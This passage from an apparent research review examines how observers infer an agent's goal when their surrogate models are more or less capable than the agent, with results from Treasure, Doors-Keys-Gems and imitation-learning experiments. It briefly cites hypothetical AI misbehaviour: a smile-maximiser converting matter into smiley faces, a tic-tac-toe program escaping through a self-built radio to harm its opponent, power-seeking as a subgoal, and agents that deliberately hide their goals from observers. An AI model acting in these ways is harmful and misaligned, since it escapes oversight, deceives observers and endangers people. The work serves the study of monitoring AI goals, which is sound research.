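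### When outcomes mislead

Observers often have to infer an agent's goal before it has finished acting, and many goals require the same intermediate steps. Arbital notes that an observer may be more certain of a capable agent's instrumental strategies, the means it uses, than of its goals. For example, someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses the claim that power is a useful subgoal for a wide range of final goals. It argues that the claim's strength depends on which goals superintelligent agents are likely to have and how rational they are.

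An agent that earns money might intend to fund a hospital or an election campaign, and the earnings do not show which.

A capability gap can also produce evidence for a wrong goal. Suppose a third candidate goal is to get rich. The surrogate for this goal has learned to trade shares, while the surrogate for funding a hospital never learned to trade and asks for donations instead. A target agent that trades well to fund a hospital will look as if it wants money for its own sake. Arbital suggests that if the past consequences of an agent's actions have a compact description, an observer might infer that they are the agent's goal. An observer who did so here would mistake getting rich, the agent's means of funding the hospital, for its goal.

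#### Outcomes the observer did not count as success

A stronger agent may also reach its goal in a form that the observer did not recognize as the goal. In Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, a programmer tells an AI to produce smiles and expects it to make people happy. The AI finds that it can produce many more smiles by converting matter into tiny molecular smiley faces. In the page's notation, the programmer considers a set of policies and finds that π₁ scores highest on the stated goal, U. The AI searches a larger set that also contains π₀, and

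E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]

where E[U | π] is the expected score of policy π. Arbital's concern is that π₀ may be harmful. It also creates a problem for goal inference, because no surrogate built from the programmer's ideas would follow π₀. The observer would see an outcome that does not resemble the predicted one and might conclude that the agent was not pursuing U.

In a 2009 talk described on Arbital, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing sensory data over time. He expected this goal to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky objected that the AI would gain more compression by building devices that encrypt regular streams of ones and zeros and later reveal the key. The encrypted data look random until the key arrives, and then they compress almost completely. An observer whose surrogate for this goal paints pictures and runs experiments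 would have trouble recognizing the same goal in an agent that builds encryption devices.

If the candidate goal is a precise reward function, the observer can calculate how much reward the agent's outcome earns instead of comparing that outcome with the surrogate's. The encryption devices would score extremely well. A high score does not prove that the agent has this goal, but it does mean that the strangeness of the outcome is not evidence against the goal. The observer cannot do this calculation with only a verbal description such as "make people smile".

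Watching a less capable version of the agent may give no warning, because the unforeseen option may become available only after its abilities improve. (Evidence of such shifts appears under "Experiments in which the same objective yields different behaviour as capability rises".)

#### Uneven competence

Predicting success also requires that the agent be competent at the task, and a program that is stronger overall may be weaker in some situations. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a chess position in which White has extra but useless pieces. A human can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluates the position as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the point where the rules impose a draw. An observer who was certain that Stockfish would win as White could mistake the draw for a sign that it was not trying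 to win.

Surprising behaviour does not prove superior ability. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an agent less competent than a human can still be unpredictable if it searches among strategies that humans have difficulty handling.

### Wrong assumptions about the available options

An observer interprets an action by comparing it with what the agent could have done instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the observer is wrong about these alternatives. In its opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a customer buys the expensive one because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she saw both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

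Freedman and colleagues use the Boltzmann model from the previous section:

P(choice | goal) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / Σ exp(β × reward of each option)

The sum runs over the choice set, which is every option the agent could have chosen. If the observer wrongly includes an option that would have been excellent for the true goal, the sum grows and the true goal loses probability.

They classified errors by how the observer's assumed choice set differs from the real one and by whether the best option in either set was really available to the agent. They then tested each class on four grids containing lava. A simulated human demonstrated the best route in its own choice set, and a robot inferred how much the human cared about lava and route length. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by acting on this inference instead of one that used the correct choice set. Negative regret means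 the error helped.

| Class | The observer's assumed choice set | Was the best option available to the agent? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Includes some unavailable options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Includes some unavailable options | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.06 |

The errors in the A classes were almost harmless on average. Swapping the two choice sets turns an A1 error into an A2 error with an equal and opposite effect. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the agent would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely in either order. Individual errors can still be harmful. The robot tended to be overconfident in A1 and underconfident in A2.

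The median regret was zero in every class, so a typical error did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high mean in B3 came from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

#### How the observer infers the opposite goal

In one B3 case, the human could demonstrate only two routes, both long and full of lava, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot did not know about the worse route and believed that shorter routes with less lava were available. It concluded that the human wanted long routes and as much lava as possible.

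A simplified version shows the arithmetic. An agent must cross either three or four squares of lava, and it chooses three. The observer considers two goals equally likely at first: avoiding lava, which gives −1 point per square, and seeking lava, which gives +1. With β set to 1, the results are:

| Routes the observer thinks the agent could take | Probability of the choice if it avoids lava | Probability of the choice if it seeks lava | Odds |
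|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 squares (correct) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.7 to 1 for avoiding |
| 0, 1 or 3 squares (B3) | 0.035 | 0.84 | 24 to 1 for seeking |
| 0, 1, 3 or 4 squares (B2) | 0.035 | 0.26 | 7 to 1 for seeking |

In the B3 row, the agent appears to have picked the worst available route for avoiding lava. Adding the route with four squares reduces the error because the agent evidently rejected a route that crosses even more lava.

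Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes B3 errors less likely. Their evidence is limited because they mostly drew the choice sets at random, and a large choice set can still mislead the observer. In a separate experiment, the human considered only routes that ended at a particular goal square, while the robot also considered a route that avoided the lava. This error fits class B2 and caused a regret of 0.67, well above the average for that class.

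#### Options only the agent knows about

In both B classes, the agent is less able than the observer assumed. A1 covers an agent with extra options, but only if it has no reason to use them. Freedman and colleagues set aside the case in which the agent takes an option missing from the observer's set. They argue that the observer would see the agent do something supposedly impossible, realize its model was wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

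This works if the new option is a visibly new action, but a capable agent may instead combine familiar actions in an unfamiliar way. In the tunnel example, the surrogates could also take each individual step, so no step looked impossible. The problem is harder to notice when a surrogate gives every action some minimum probability, because then no action has zero probability.

### Extra information and longer plans

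Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe related errors about an agent's actions, information and plans. For example, if an agent has fewer options than the observer believes, the observer may infer that the agent strongly prefers to avoid an action that it cannot take.

A more capable agent is hard to interpret mainly because of what it knows and how it plans. If it knows more than the observer realizes, a plan that is optimal for its goal can look irrational. For example, a driver who has heard about an accident ahead may leave the motorway early, and an observer who hasn't heard the news may think she is going somewhere else. An observer can also overestimate what an agent knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew this may infer that she wanted a walk.

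When an agent follows a long plan, a model that assumes the wrong goal can still predict most of its behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model with the right goal could predict all 100 days, but small errors about how the task serves the goal can reduce its accuracy below 99%. A surrogate that plans less well than the target agent is likely to make such errors.

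The difference becomes obvious if a shortcut to the goal appears. A person who wants the result takes it, but the model based on her enjoying the task predicts that she will keep working. Steinhardt and Evans consider it a reasonable objection that the details of her work would reveal her purpose even without a shortcut. But they point out that simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models based on grammar, contrary to what linguistic theory suggested. They propose, as a possible remedy, focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward.

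In another simulation, an observer tried to infer how much Alice cared about a tedious task with a nine-day deadline, which she put off until the last possible day. One version of the observer assumed that she acted optimally apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it was very confident that she did not care about the task, and it would have been wrong if it had stopped watching then. When she finally did the work, it attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned almost to where it had started. A second version allowed for the possibility that Alice gave too much weight to immediate costs, and it never became confident that she did not care.

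### Where computation can close the gap

Yampolskiy presents the unpredictability of AI as an impossibility result and relates it to Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can determine for every program whether it will behave in a given non-trivial way. The theorem does not rule out predicting one agent in a small environment. In tic-tac-toe, the players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can work out the best moves in every position. No opponent, however intelligent, can do better than draw against someone who knows the basic strategies.

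According to *Vingean agency*, Bob no longer needs to model Alice purely through her goals if he comes to understand more than she does or can calculate further. Extra computation can similarly help a surrogate match the agent's capability. In small grids such as those of Freedman and colleagues, a standard algorithm finds an optimal policy for each reward function, so no surrogate is weaker than the agent. However, an optimal surrogate may be too strong to represent an agent that makes mistakes.

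Computation cannot supply facts missing from the observer's model. An exhaustive search of a map that omits the tunnel would produce surrogates that made the same mistake as before. Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can use facts unknown to the observer to form strategies that the observer would not recognize in advance as successful. For example, people in the 11th century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they did not know the physics that makes it work.

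*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence's inventions may look familiar, because even a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics and is very unlikely to overturn the known ones. This is a good reason to expect limits on what an agent can build, but it is less useful for predicting how an agent will exploit a piece of software, since we cannot learn from the laws of physics which bugs the software contains.

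An agent can also be unpredictable in one respect and predictable in another. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the pieces. The novice can rely on this because the program cannot act outside the game. Yudkowsky also imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns its own circuits into a radio, reaches the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. A complete list of tic-tac-toe strategies would omit this plan, so before relying on such a list, an observer must check that the agent can act only through the game.

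## Experiments that vary the gap in ability between surrogate and agent

Researchers who build the target agent know its goal and can set its ability separately from the surrogates'. In *Beyond Goal Recognition*, Mantik, Dann and colleagues (2025) did this in a small game called Treasure and found that a gap in either direction made the wrong goal look more likely. Earlier experiments with planning agents mostly found much milder effects.

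### The Treasure experiment

In Treasure, an agent crosses a grid to collect either a red gem or a yellow one. Two routes lead to each gem, a short one past monsters and a longer one without obstacles. If the agent fails to get past a monster, the game ends. Its chance of getting past depends on its ability, through a formula adapted from the Elo ratings of chess players:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

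Every monster has a difficulty of 100, so an agent with an ability of 100 gets past a monster half the time, and an agent with an ability of 500 does so about 91% of the time.

This difference affects which route is worth taking. Suppose the gem loses 5% of its value with each step the agent needs to reach it. The weaker agent should then take a short cut past one monster only if it saves at least 14 steps, while the stronger agent should take it if it saves at least two. When the short cut saves between two and 13 steps, the two agents take different routes to the same gem.

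Mantik and colleagues computed a surrogate for each combination of gem and ability. They compared an observer who had only the two low-ability surrogates with one who had only the two high-ability surrogates, and averaged each result over 1,000 of the target agent's trajectories.

| Target agent | Observer's surrogates | Probability of the true goal | Probability of the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
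| Low ability | Low ability | 0.895 | 0.105 |
| Low ability | High ability | 0.237 | 0.763 |
| High ability | High ability | 0.638 | 0.362 |
| High ability | Low ability | 0.296 | 0.704 |

The target agent wanted the same gem in all four rows, and the results for the other gem were symmetrical. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two goals when it discusses the high-ability agent, but the tables and the description of the set-up are consistent.)

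With two candidate goals, surrogates that carried no information would leave the probability of the correct goal at 0.5. Both mismatched observers ended up well below that, so their surrogates misled them. Mantik and colleagues also calculated a score that adds up how improbable each surrogate makes the observed actions, so lower is better. When the observer used low-ability surrogates for the high-ability agent, the surrogate for the wrong gem scored better, 85.2 against 87.1. This meets the KL condition described under "When a wrong assumption about ability produces a wrong goal in theory", so watching more games would make the observer more certain of the wrong gem.

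The paper does not trace how the reversal happens, but a simple map can produce one. Suppose the left path leads to the red gem past monsters and to the yellow gem by a long, safe route, and the right path is the same with the gems swapped. A skilled agent that wants the red gem goes left, past the monsters. The unskilled surrogate for the red gem goes right to avoid them, and the one for the yellow gem goes left for the same reason. An observer who has only these surrogates will conclude that the skilled agent wants the yellow gem.

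The averages do not show how the errors were distributed. An average of 0.704 could mean that the observer mildly favoured the wrong gem in every game, or that it was nearly certain of the wrong gem in most games and right in the rest.

### Adding ability to the hypotheses

A third observer had all four surrogates and inferred the gem and the ability together. It gave the highest probability to the correct combination for both agents:

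| Hypothesis | Low-ability agent | High-ability agent |
|---|---|---|
| True goal, low ability | 0.786 | 0.106 |
| True goal, high ability | 0.026 | 0.392 |
| Wrong goal, low ability | 0.096 | 0.273 |
| Wrong goal, high ability | 0.093 | 0.229 |

Mantik and colleagues conclude that modelling ability improves goal recognition. The table supports this for the low-ability agent, whose true goal gets a probability of 0.812 when the probabilities for the two ability levels are added. For the high-ability agent, the same sum is only 0.498, so the observer cannot tell which gem the agent wants, even though it ranks the correct combination of goal and ability first.

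This is better than giving the wrong gem a probability of 0.704, because an observer that knows it is uncertain can look for more evidence. But it is worse than the 0.638 that the observer reached with high-ability surrogates alone, because here the observer did not know the agent's ability in advance. It could infer little about that ability from the behaviour in these games, and gave a probability of only 0.621 that the high-ability agent had high ability.

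Inferring both the agent's goal and its ability also requires more surrogates. For example, ten goals at five levels of ability would need 50. Mantik and colleagues suggest training one network that takes the agent's attributes as an additional input. They tested this on agents with different preferences between two items, not on agents with different abilities. The network identified the preferences of agents that used the same network. It did slightly worse with separately trained agents, but still ranked the correct preference in the top three of nine.

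Treasure is a very small test, with two goals and two levels of ability. The target agent's true level was always one of those the third observer considered. The same algorithm also produced the surrogates and the agent, so they differed only in the ability the researchers set.

### Agents with a limited search budget

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, a 2020 paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, tested a wider variety of mismatches and found that most of them did little harm. Each simulated agent explores possible future states one at a time until it has used up a search budget, follows a partial plan to a promising state, and then plans again from there. It also replans if it ends up somewhere unexpected. The agent draws a new random budget for each search, averaging 38 states in the standard setting.

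A heuristic, which is a quick estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, guides the search:

P(explore state s next) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s, goal)] / γ)

Here c(s) is the cost of reaching s, h is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from s to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. An agent can therefore be weak because of a small budget, erratic search or a poor heuristic.

The observer uses copies of this planner as surrogates. It starts with ten copies for each candidate goal, extends their plans as the agent moves, and gives more weight to copies whose plans match what it sees. The planner follows even a bad plan consistently, whereas an agent in the Boltzmann model knows the value of every action and sometimes slips. If an agent walks past a key and later turns back to fetch it, an observer using the planning model interprets the return as a new plan, which is strong evidence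 of which door the agent wants to open, rather than as the series of slips it would be under the Boltzmann model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured robustness in two tasks. In Doors, Keys and Gems, an agent moves through a maze to get one of three gems, and each key opens one door once. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The observer always assumed that the agent used the standard planner, but the researchers varied the agent. Accuracy is the share of runs in which the observer ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33 in the maze and 0.20 with the blocks.

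| Target agent | Doors, Keys and Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Same planner as the surrogates | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Search budget of 76 states on average | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Search budget of 18 states | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Search budget of 8 states | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Better heuristic | 0.90 | not tested |
| Poorer heuristic | not tested | 0.43 |
| Optimal planner | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | 0.58 | 0.82 |
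| Five human volunteers | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The goals of agents more able than the surrogates were about as easy to recognize as those of agents that matched the surrogates. Doubling the search budget made almost no difference. Optimal agents' goals were slightly easier to recognize in the maze and slightly harder with the blocks. Most of the accuracies are multiples of 1/30 or 1/15, which suggests that each was calculated from 15 or 30 runs. The standard error would then be around eight to ten percentage points, so neither difference for optimal agents is strong evidence of a real effect.

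The 0.90 for agents with a better heuristic is also uncertain, because the paper's supplement reports 0.80 for the same pairing. These agents estimated distances along the maze's corridors, while the surrogates ignored the walls. The same table in the supplement reports 0.83 for matched agents, which would mean that the better heuristic made no difference, but it did no noticeable harm by either figure.

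#### Separating mismatch from erratic behaviour

The lowest accuracy in the table, 0.43, came from agents that were less able than the surrogates. The agents' heuristic only counted the unmet conditions for the finished word. Moving a block out of the way does not reduce this count, so the agents could not tell a useful preparatory move from a pointless one and acted largely at random. Their behaviour hardly depended on their goal, so it gave the observer little evidence about it. This was a bigger problem than the mismatch, since the supplement reports an even lower accuracy, 0.37, when the observer's surrogates used the same poor heuristic as the agents.

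The supplement also reverses the roles and gives the observer the weaker planner, which is the situation an observer of a powerful AI system should expect:

| What the surrogates lacked | Task | Accuracy with weaker surrogates | Accuracy with matched surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search budget (8 states instead of 38) | Doors, Keys and Gems | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Search budget (8 states instead of 38) | Block Words | 0.83 | 0.87 |
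| A heuristic that accounts for walls | Doors, Keys and Gems | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| A heuristic that recognizes preparatory moves | Block Words | 0.33 | 0.77 |

Surrogates with about a fifth of the agent's search budget recognized its goal as well as matched surrogates did. They planned only a few moves ahead, but a reasonable heuristic still pointed those moves in the right direction. Surrogates with the poor heuristic performed only a little better than guessing, even with the full budget. A surrogate for a frontier AI system could therefore be useful with far less computation than the system, as long as it can roughly estimate progress toward a goal.

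Accuracy was 0.33 with five candidates because the surrogates with the poor heuristic predicted little, which gave the observer little evidence. The mismatched surrogates in Treasure failed differently, by making definite predictions that favoured the wrong gem.

### Directness and route

The two papers' results are compatible if the effect of a capability gap depends on how the extra ability changes the agent's behavior. In the maze and block experiments, a more able agent mostly does what a weaker agent with the same goal is trying to do, but with fewer wasted moves. In Treasure, a more able agent takes a different route to the same gem, and that route resembles a weaker agent's route to the other gem. Neither paper proposes this explanation or tests it directly.

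A small calculation shows why directness in the agent does not hurt inference. At each step, an agent moves towards gem A or gem B. The surrogate for A moves towards A 70% of the time, and the surrogate for B does so 30% of the time. An agent that wants A and behaves exactly like its surrogate provides 0.34 nats of evidence for A per step on average. A perfect agent, which always moves towards A, provides 0.85 nats. Its KL divergence from the surrogate for A is 0.36 nats, up from zero, but its divergence from the surrogate for B rises much more, to 1.20 nats. The observer therefore identifies the perfect agent's goal faster than that of the agent that behaves like its surrogate.

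Now suppose that the agent acquires a skill that opens a quicker way to A through B's side of the map. It always goes that way, and every step provides 0.85 nats of evidence for B. In both cases the agent is perfectly efficient and has the same goal. Which goal the evidence favors depends on whether the agent's ability shifts it towards actions that the surrogate for the true goal takes more often than the rival surrogate does.

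The same skill can therefore be harmless on one map and misleading on another. If both routes to the red gem in Treasure started on the left and both routes to the yellow gem on the right, the ability to get past monsters would affect how quickly the agent arrived but not which gem it seemed to want. An observer can check for this problem by building surrogates at several levels of ability and seeing whether the same action favours different goals at different levels. The check covers only skills the observer can give a surrogate.

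#### Failures that look like choices

A change of route can also mislead when the surrogates are stronger than the agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe runs of Doors, Keys and Gems in which a short-sighted agent wants the blue gem, which lies behind more than one door. In one run, the agent ignores two keys it will need, goes straight to the first door and uses up its only key. After that, it can no longer get the gem.

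An agent that planned well would never do this on the way to the blue gem. In a similar run, an observer that used optimal plans inferred that the agent wanted the yellow gem, because that was the only gem still within reach. An observer that used the Boltzmann model inferred the red gem. The observer with budget-limited surrogates correctly inferred the blue gem slightly before the agent made its mistake, because a planner that looks only a few moves ahead would also head for the nearest door.

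Such failures were rare in the paper's larger data sets because most of the tasks did not allow irreversible mistakes. In these data sets, optimal plans did about as well as budget-limited surrogates, even for agents with limited budgets. After three quarters of the actions, the method based on optimal plans gave the true goal an average probability of 0.64 in the maze, against 0.54 for the budget-limited surrogates. It was also ahead in a computer-intrusion task with 20 possible goals (1.00 against 0.80), but slightly behind in the other two tasks. However, it needed up to 30 times as much computation.

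#### Ability that changes the outcome

An agent's ability sometimes determines what it ends up with as well as how it gets there. In another of Mantik and colleagues' experiments, an agent gathers materials and makes either an axe, worth 1 point, or a bridge, worth 0.7. The axe takes two crafting steps and the bridge takes one. Each step succeeds half the time for an agent with an ability of 100 and about 91% of the time for one with an ability of 500.

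Leaving aside a small reward for materials and any repeated attempts, the weaker agent can expect 0.25 points from trying to make the axe and 0.35 from trying to make the bridge, while the stronger agent can expect 0.83 and 0.64. Both agents have the same reward function, but the weaker one does best to make bridges and the stronger one to make axes. An observer whose candidate goals were "make an axe" and "make a bridge" would wrongly conclude that the agents wanted different things, even if it scored outcomes instead of actions.

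The researchers used this task to test whether an observer who knew the reward function could infer the agent's ability. The observer became almost certain of the stronger agent's ability level within 30 steps. It mistook the weaker agent for the stronger one during the first 20 steps, while both were still collecting the same materials. By the end of the 100-step game, it gave the weaker agent's correct level a probability of about 0.7.

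Another test in the same game revealed an error that can occur without any gap in ability. Some agents could not tell wood from grass, so one that wanted wood should have behaved exactly like one that wanted grass. The probabilities assigned to the two goals should have stayed near one half, but they drifted away from it. Mantik and colleagues attribute this to small accidental differences between the trained policies. An observer can measure such differences by training several surrogates for the same goal and comparing them.

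### Cheaper planners as surrogates

The work on planning agents builds on 2010 experiments in which Ramírez and Geffner kept the agent fixed and varied the quality of the planner that stood in for it. Their greedy planner, which stopped at the first plan it found, did badly at recognizing words from block moves because it could get either of the two plan costs their method compares wrong.

Suppose the shortest plan for the true word takes 10 moves if it includes the observed actions and 12 if it does not. With β set to 1, the method gives the observed actions a probability of 0.88 under that goal. If the greedy planner finds a 13-move plan instead of the 10-move one, the probability drops to 0.27. The observed actions have a probability of 0.5 under a goal whose plan length is the same with or without them, so such a goal would now rank above the true one.

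Three wasted moves can decide the result because the 20 words share many letters and moves, so the number of moves needed differs only slightly between them. When the goals have less in common, the same errors matter less. In three of the other five tasks, including one about recognizing which servers an intruder is attacking, the greedy planner found the true goal as often as the optimal planner. In a delivery task, it found the true goal 60% of the time, compared with 90% for the optimal planner, when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, but it did as well as the optimal planner once the observer saw half of them.

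A third planner improved its plans for up to four minutes per problem. It had the true goal among its top candidates as often as the optimal planner did in every condition except one. In Block Words with a tenth of the actions visible, it succeeded in 75% of the problems, compared with 100% for the optimal planner. The optimal planner needed up to 35 minutes for a problem in Block Words, and the greedy planner needed less than one minute. For these puzzles, moderate extra computation removed nearly all of the harm from using a weak surrogate.

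These experiments provide less evidence about agents with unusual skills, because the planner always had the same actions available as the observed agents. A greedy planner could still find long plans where short ones existed. The agents followed optimal plans in four of the six tasks and less efficient plans in the other two.

Later work has mostly studied the reverse gap, in which the agent is less efficient than the observer's model. In *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) estimated the costs with a fast mathematical approximation instead of a full search. They tested it in 12 tasks, with agents that followed optimal plans and with agents whose plans were often around a third longer. They measured how much the selected goals overlapped with those an exact calculation would select, with 1 meaning that the two sets were identical. With 10% of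 the actions visible, the overlap was 0.71 for optimal agents and 0.66 for inefficient ones. With 70% visible, it was 0.86 and 0.83.

This kind of inefficiency is a lack of directness, so the small effect fits the explanation above. The effect is also small partly because of how it was measured, since the exact calculation used as the standard accounted for the inefficiency of the agent's real plan.

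*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) points out that research on recognizers that allow for inefficiency has not considered an agent that tries to hide its goal over many encounters, which requires a recognizer that keeps adapting. Such an agent deliberately picks a route that resembles one toward a different goal, and a more capable agent has more such routes to choose from.

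### Incomplete models of the environment

A surrogate can also be weak because its builder does not fully know how the environment works. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, studied two versions of this problem. In one, the descriptions of actions are incomplete. For instance, the observer may know that an agent can open a door but not whether it needs a key. In the other, the observer has learned from past data how actions change the environment, and its predictions are slightly wrong.

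For incomplete descriptions, Pereira used landmarks, which are conditions that every plan for a goal must satisfy at some point. If a gem lies behind a locked door, having the key is a landmark for getting the gem. A recognizer can score each goal by how many of its landmarks the agent has already reached, without computing any plans. Pereira extended this approach to landmarks that depend on uncertain facts. To create test problems, he removed information from complete descriptions and marked it as possible but not certain. At most levels of incompleteness, the extended recognizers performed well compared with the originals, which ignored the uncertain parts.

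Landmarks are a promising way to deal with a capability gap because different routes to a goal share them. A skilled agent and an unskilled one may cross the maze differently, but both have to pick up the key. The approach fails if the agent has a skill that makes a landmark unnecessary. An agent that can pick locks never fetches the key, so a recognizer that counts landmarks will underestimate the probability that the gem is its goal. Pereira's tests do not fully cover this case because his observer had a list of the facts in doubt. An observer who knows from such a list that the key may be optional can allow for lock-picking, which would be impossible if the observer had never considered it.

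Pereira examined how errors in a model learned from data affect existing probabilistic methods of goal recognition. The tasks involved continuous movement, including navigation, and the recognizers planned with the learned model instead of the true laws of motion. Overall, he found that recognition can remain accurate compared with earlier methods when the model is imperfect.

The effect of an unexpected action also depends on how the recognizer treats actions that its model does not allow. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a cook who picks up a plate while making soup. If the recognizer's recipe for soup does not include a plate, a strict recognizer rejects soup as the goal, even if all the cook's other actions point to it. A probabilistic recognizer only lowers the probability of soup, although repeated unexpected actions can still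 lead it to infer the wrong goal. Instead of writing such a recipe by hand, Elhadad and colleagues learn the surrogate from demonstrations.

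## Experiments that match the surrogate to the agent's ability

An observer can reduce a capability gap by giving the surrogates the target agent's strengths and weaknesses. Training on a reward rarely does this, because it pushes every surrogate towards the most efficient behaviour it can find. A surrogate that learns by imitation also picks up the demonstrator's inefficiencies and habits.

### Learning surrogates from demonstrations

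In GRAIL, Elhadad and colleagues record an agent pursuing each candidate goal and train one surrogate per goal on the recordings. They tried three training methods. Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the surrogate acts in the environment, a second network learns to tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the surrogate learns to make that harder. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is similar but also produces a reward function that accounts for the demonstrations.

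To recognize a goal, the program compares each action of the target agent, aₜ, with the action the surrogate would take in the same state:

score of a goal = −(1/T) × Σ ‖π(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here T is the number of observed steps, and the observer chooses the goal with the highest score. The difference on any one step is limited, so a single surprising action can't rule out a goal the way it can when an observer multiplies probabilities. But the score is not a probability and does not show how confident the observer should be.

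The main test took place on a 9 by 9 grid with two, four or six candidate goals. The researchers used seven recorded paths per goal for training and three for testing. Optimal agents took the shortest path, and suboptimal agents followed the same path but made needless half turns. For comparison, the researchers tested GRAQL, the reward-trained surrogates of Amado and colleagues. The table gives F1 scores with six goals and 30% of the path visible. F1 combines how often the recognizer is right when it names a goal with how often it names that goal when it should, and a perfect score is 1.

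| Surrogates | Optimal agents | Suboptimal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained (GRAQL) | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| GAIL | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The half turns lowered the reward-trained surrogates' score by 0.30 but did not lower the cloned surrogates' score. These estimates are rough because each condition had only ten runs. For suboptimal agents, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 0.76 for GRAQL and from 0.71 to 0.96 for behavioural cloning. Imitation did not help in every condition. With two goals and 10% of the path visible, GRAQL scored 0.83 on suboptimal agents, while GAIL and AIRL scored 0.57 and 0.53.

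The benefit was clearest for agents with a fixed habit. In one version of the grocery example, the agent always went north then east to one goal, and east then south to the other. After seeing 20% to 40% of the path, all three kinds of imitation surrogate identified the goal perfectly. GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than guessing.

For each column of the table, the imitation surrogates learned from the same kind of agent that they later had to recognize. The experiment therefore shows how well surrogates work when they match the target agent, but not when their demonstrations come from a weaker one. The half turns also slowed the agent without changing its route, so the test did not include the kind of gap that misled the observer in Treasure.

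The greater obstacle is that every demonstration must be labelled with the goal the agent was pursuing. An observer trying to infer an AI system's goal may have many recordings of the system, but cannot sort them by goal without already knowing those goals. Recordings of people or other AI systems with known goals would solve the labelling problem but bring back the capability gap.

### Learning how the agent plans

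The observer may, however, know what the agent wants in some tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used such tasks to learn how an agent plans, and then used the learned planner to infer what it wanted elsewhere. Their procedure has two steps:

1. Give a neural network the map and the known reward of each task, and adjust the network until its output matches the agent's policy.
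2. Keep the network fixed. For each new task, adjust a guessed reward until the network's output matches the agent's policy there.

In symbols, f is the network, θ its parameters, R the reward, and "loss" the mismatch between the network's output and the observed policy:

θ = the value that minimizes loss(f_θ(known tasks, known R), observed policies)

R = the value that minimizes loss(f_θ(new task, R), observed policy)

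Both steps rely on gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the loss. This works only if a small change in the reward produces a small change in the planner's output. Exact planners that always pick the best action don't behave this way, so the researchers used a network that approximates such a planner.

They also tried a version for observers who know none of the rewards. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal agent on simulated tasks, then adjusts the network and the guessed rewards together. Without the first step, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from its reward.

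The tests used 14 by 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Of the six simulated agents, one planned optimally and five had a systematic bias. A myopic agent saw only nearby rewards, an overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimated it. The other two gave too much weight to immediate rewards. One failed to foresee that it would be tempted, while the other took detours to avoid temptation. Each agent also had a noisy version that chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities.

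Shah and colleagues measured success by planning optimally for the inferred reward and calculating what share of the maximum true reward this earned. Averaged separately over the six noise-free and the six noisy agents, their results are:

| How the observer models the agent's planning | Noise-free agents | Noisy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Network that learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
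| Network that learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Network that imitates an optimal agent | 87% | 47% |
| Network that imitates a Boltzmann agent | 75% | 85% |
| Exact optimal planner | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was the safest choice overall, because each fixed assumption did badly on one group of agents. But approximating the planner with a network reduced the reward. For the optimal agent, the exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards earned 86.9%. The exact planner also did better for each of the five noise-free agents with a bias, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal. On these tasks, an imprecise planner lowered the reward more than a wrong assumption about bias did.

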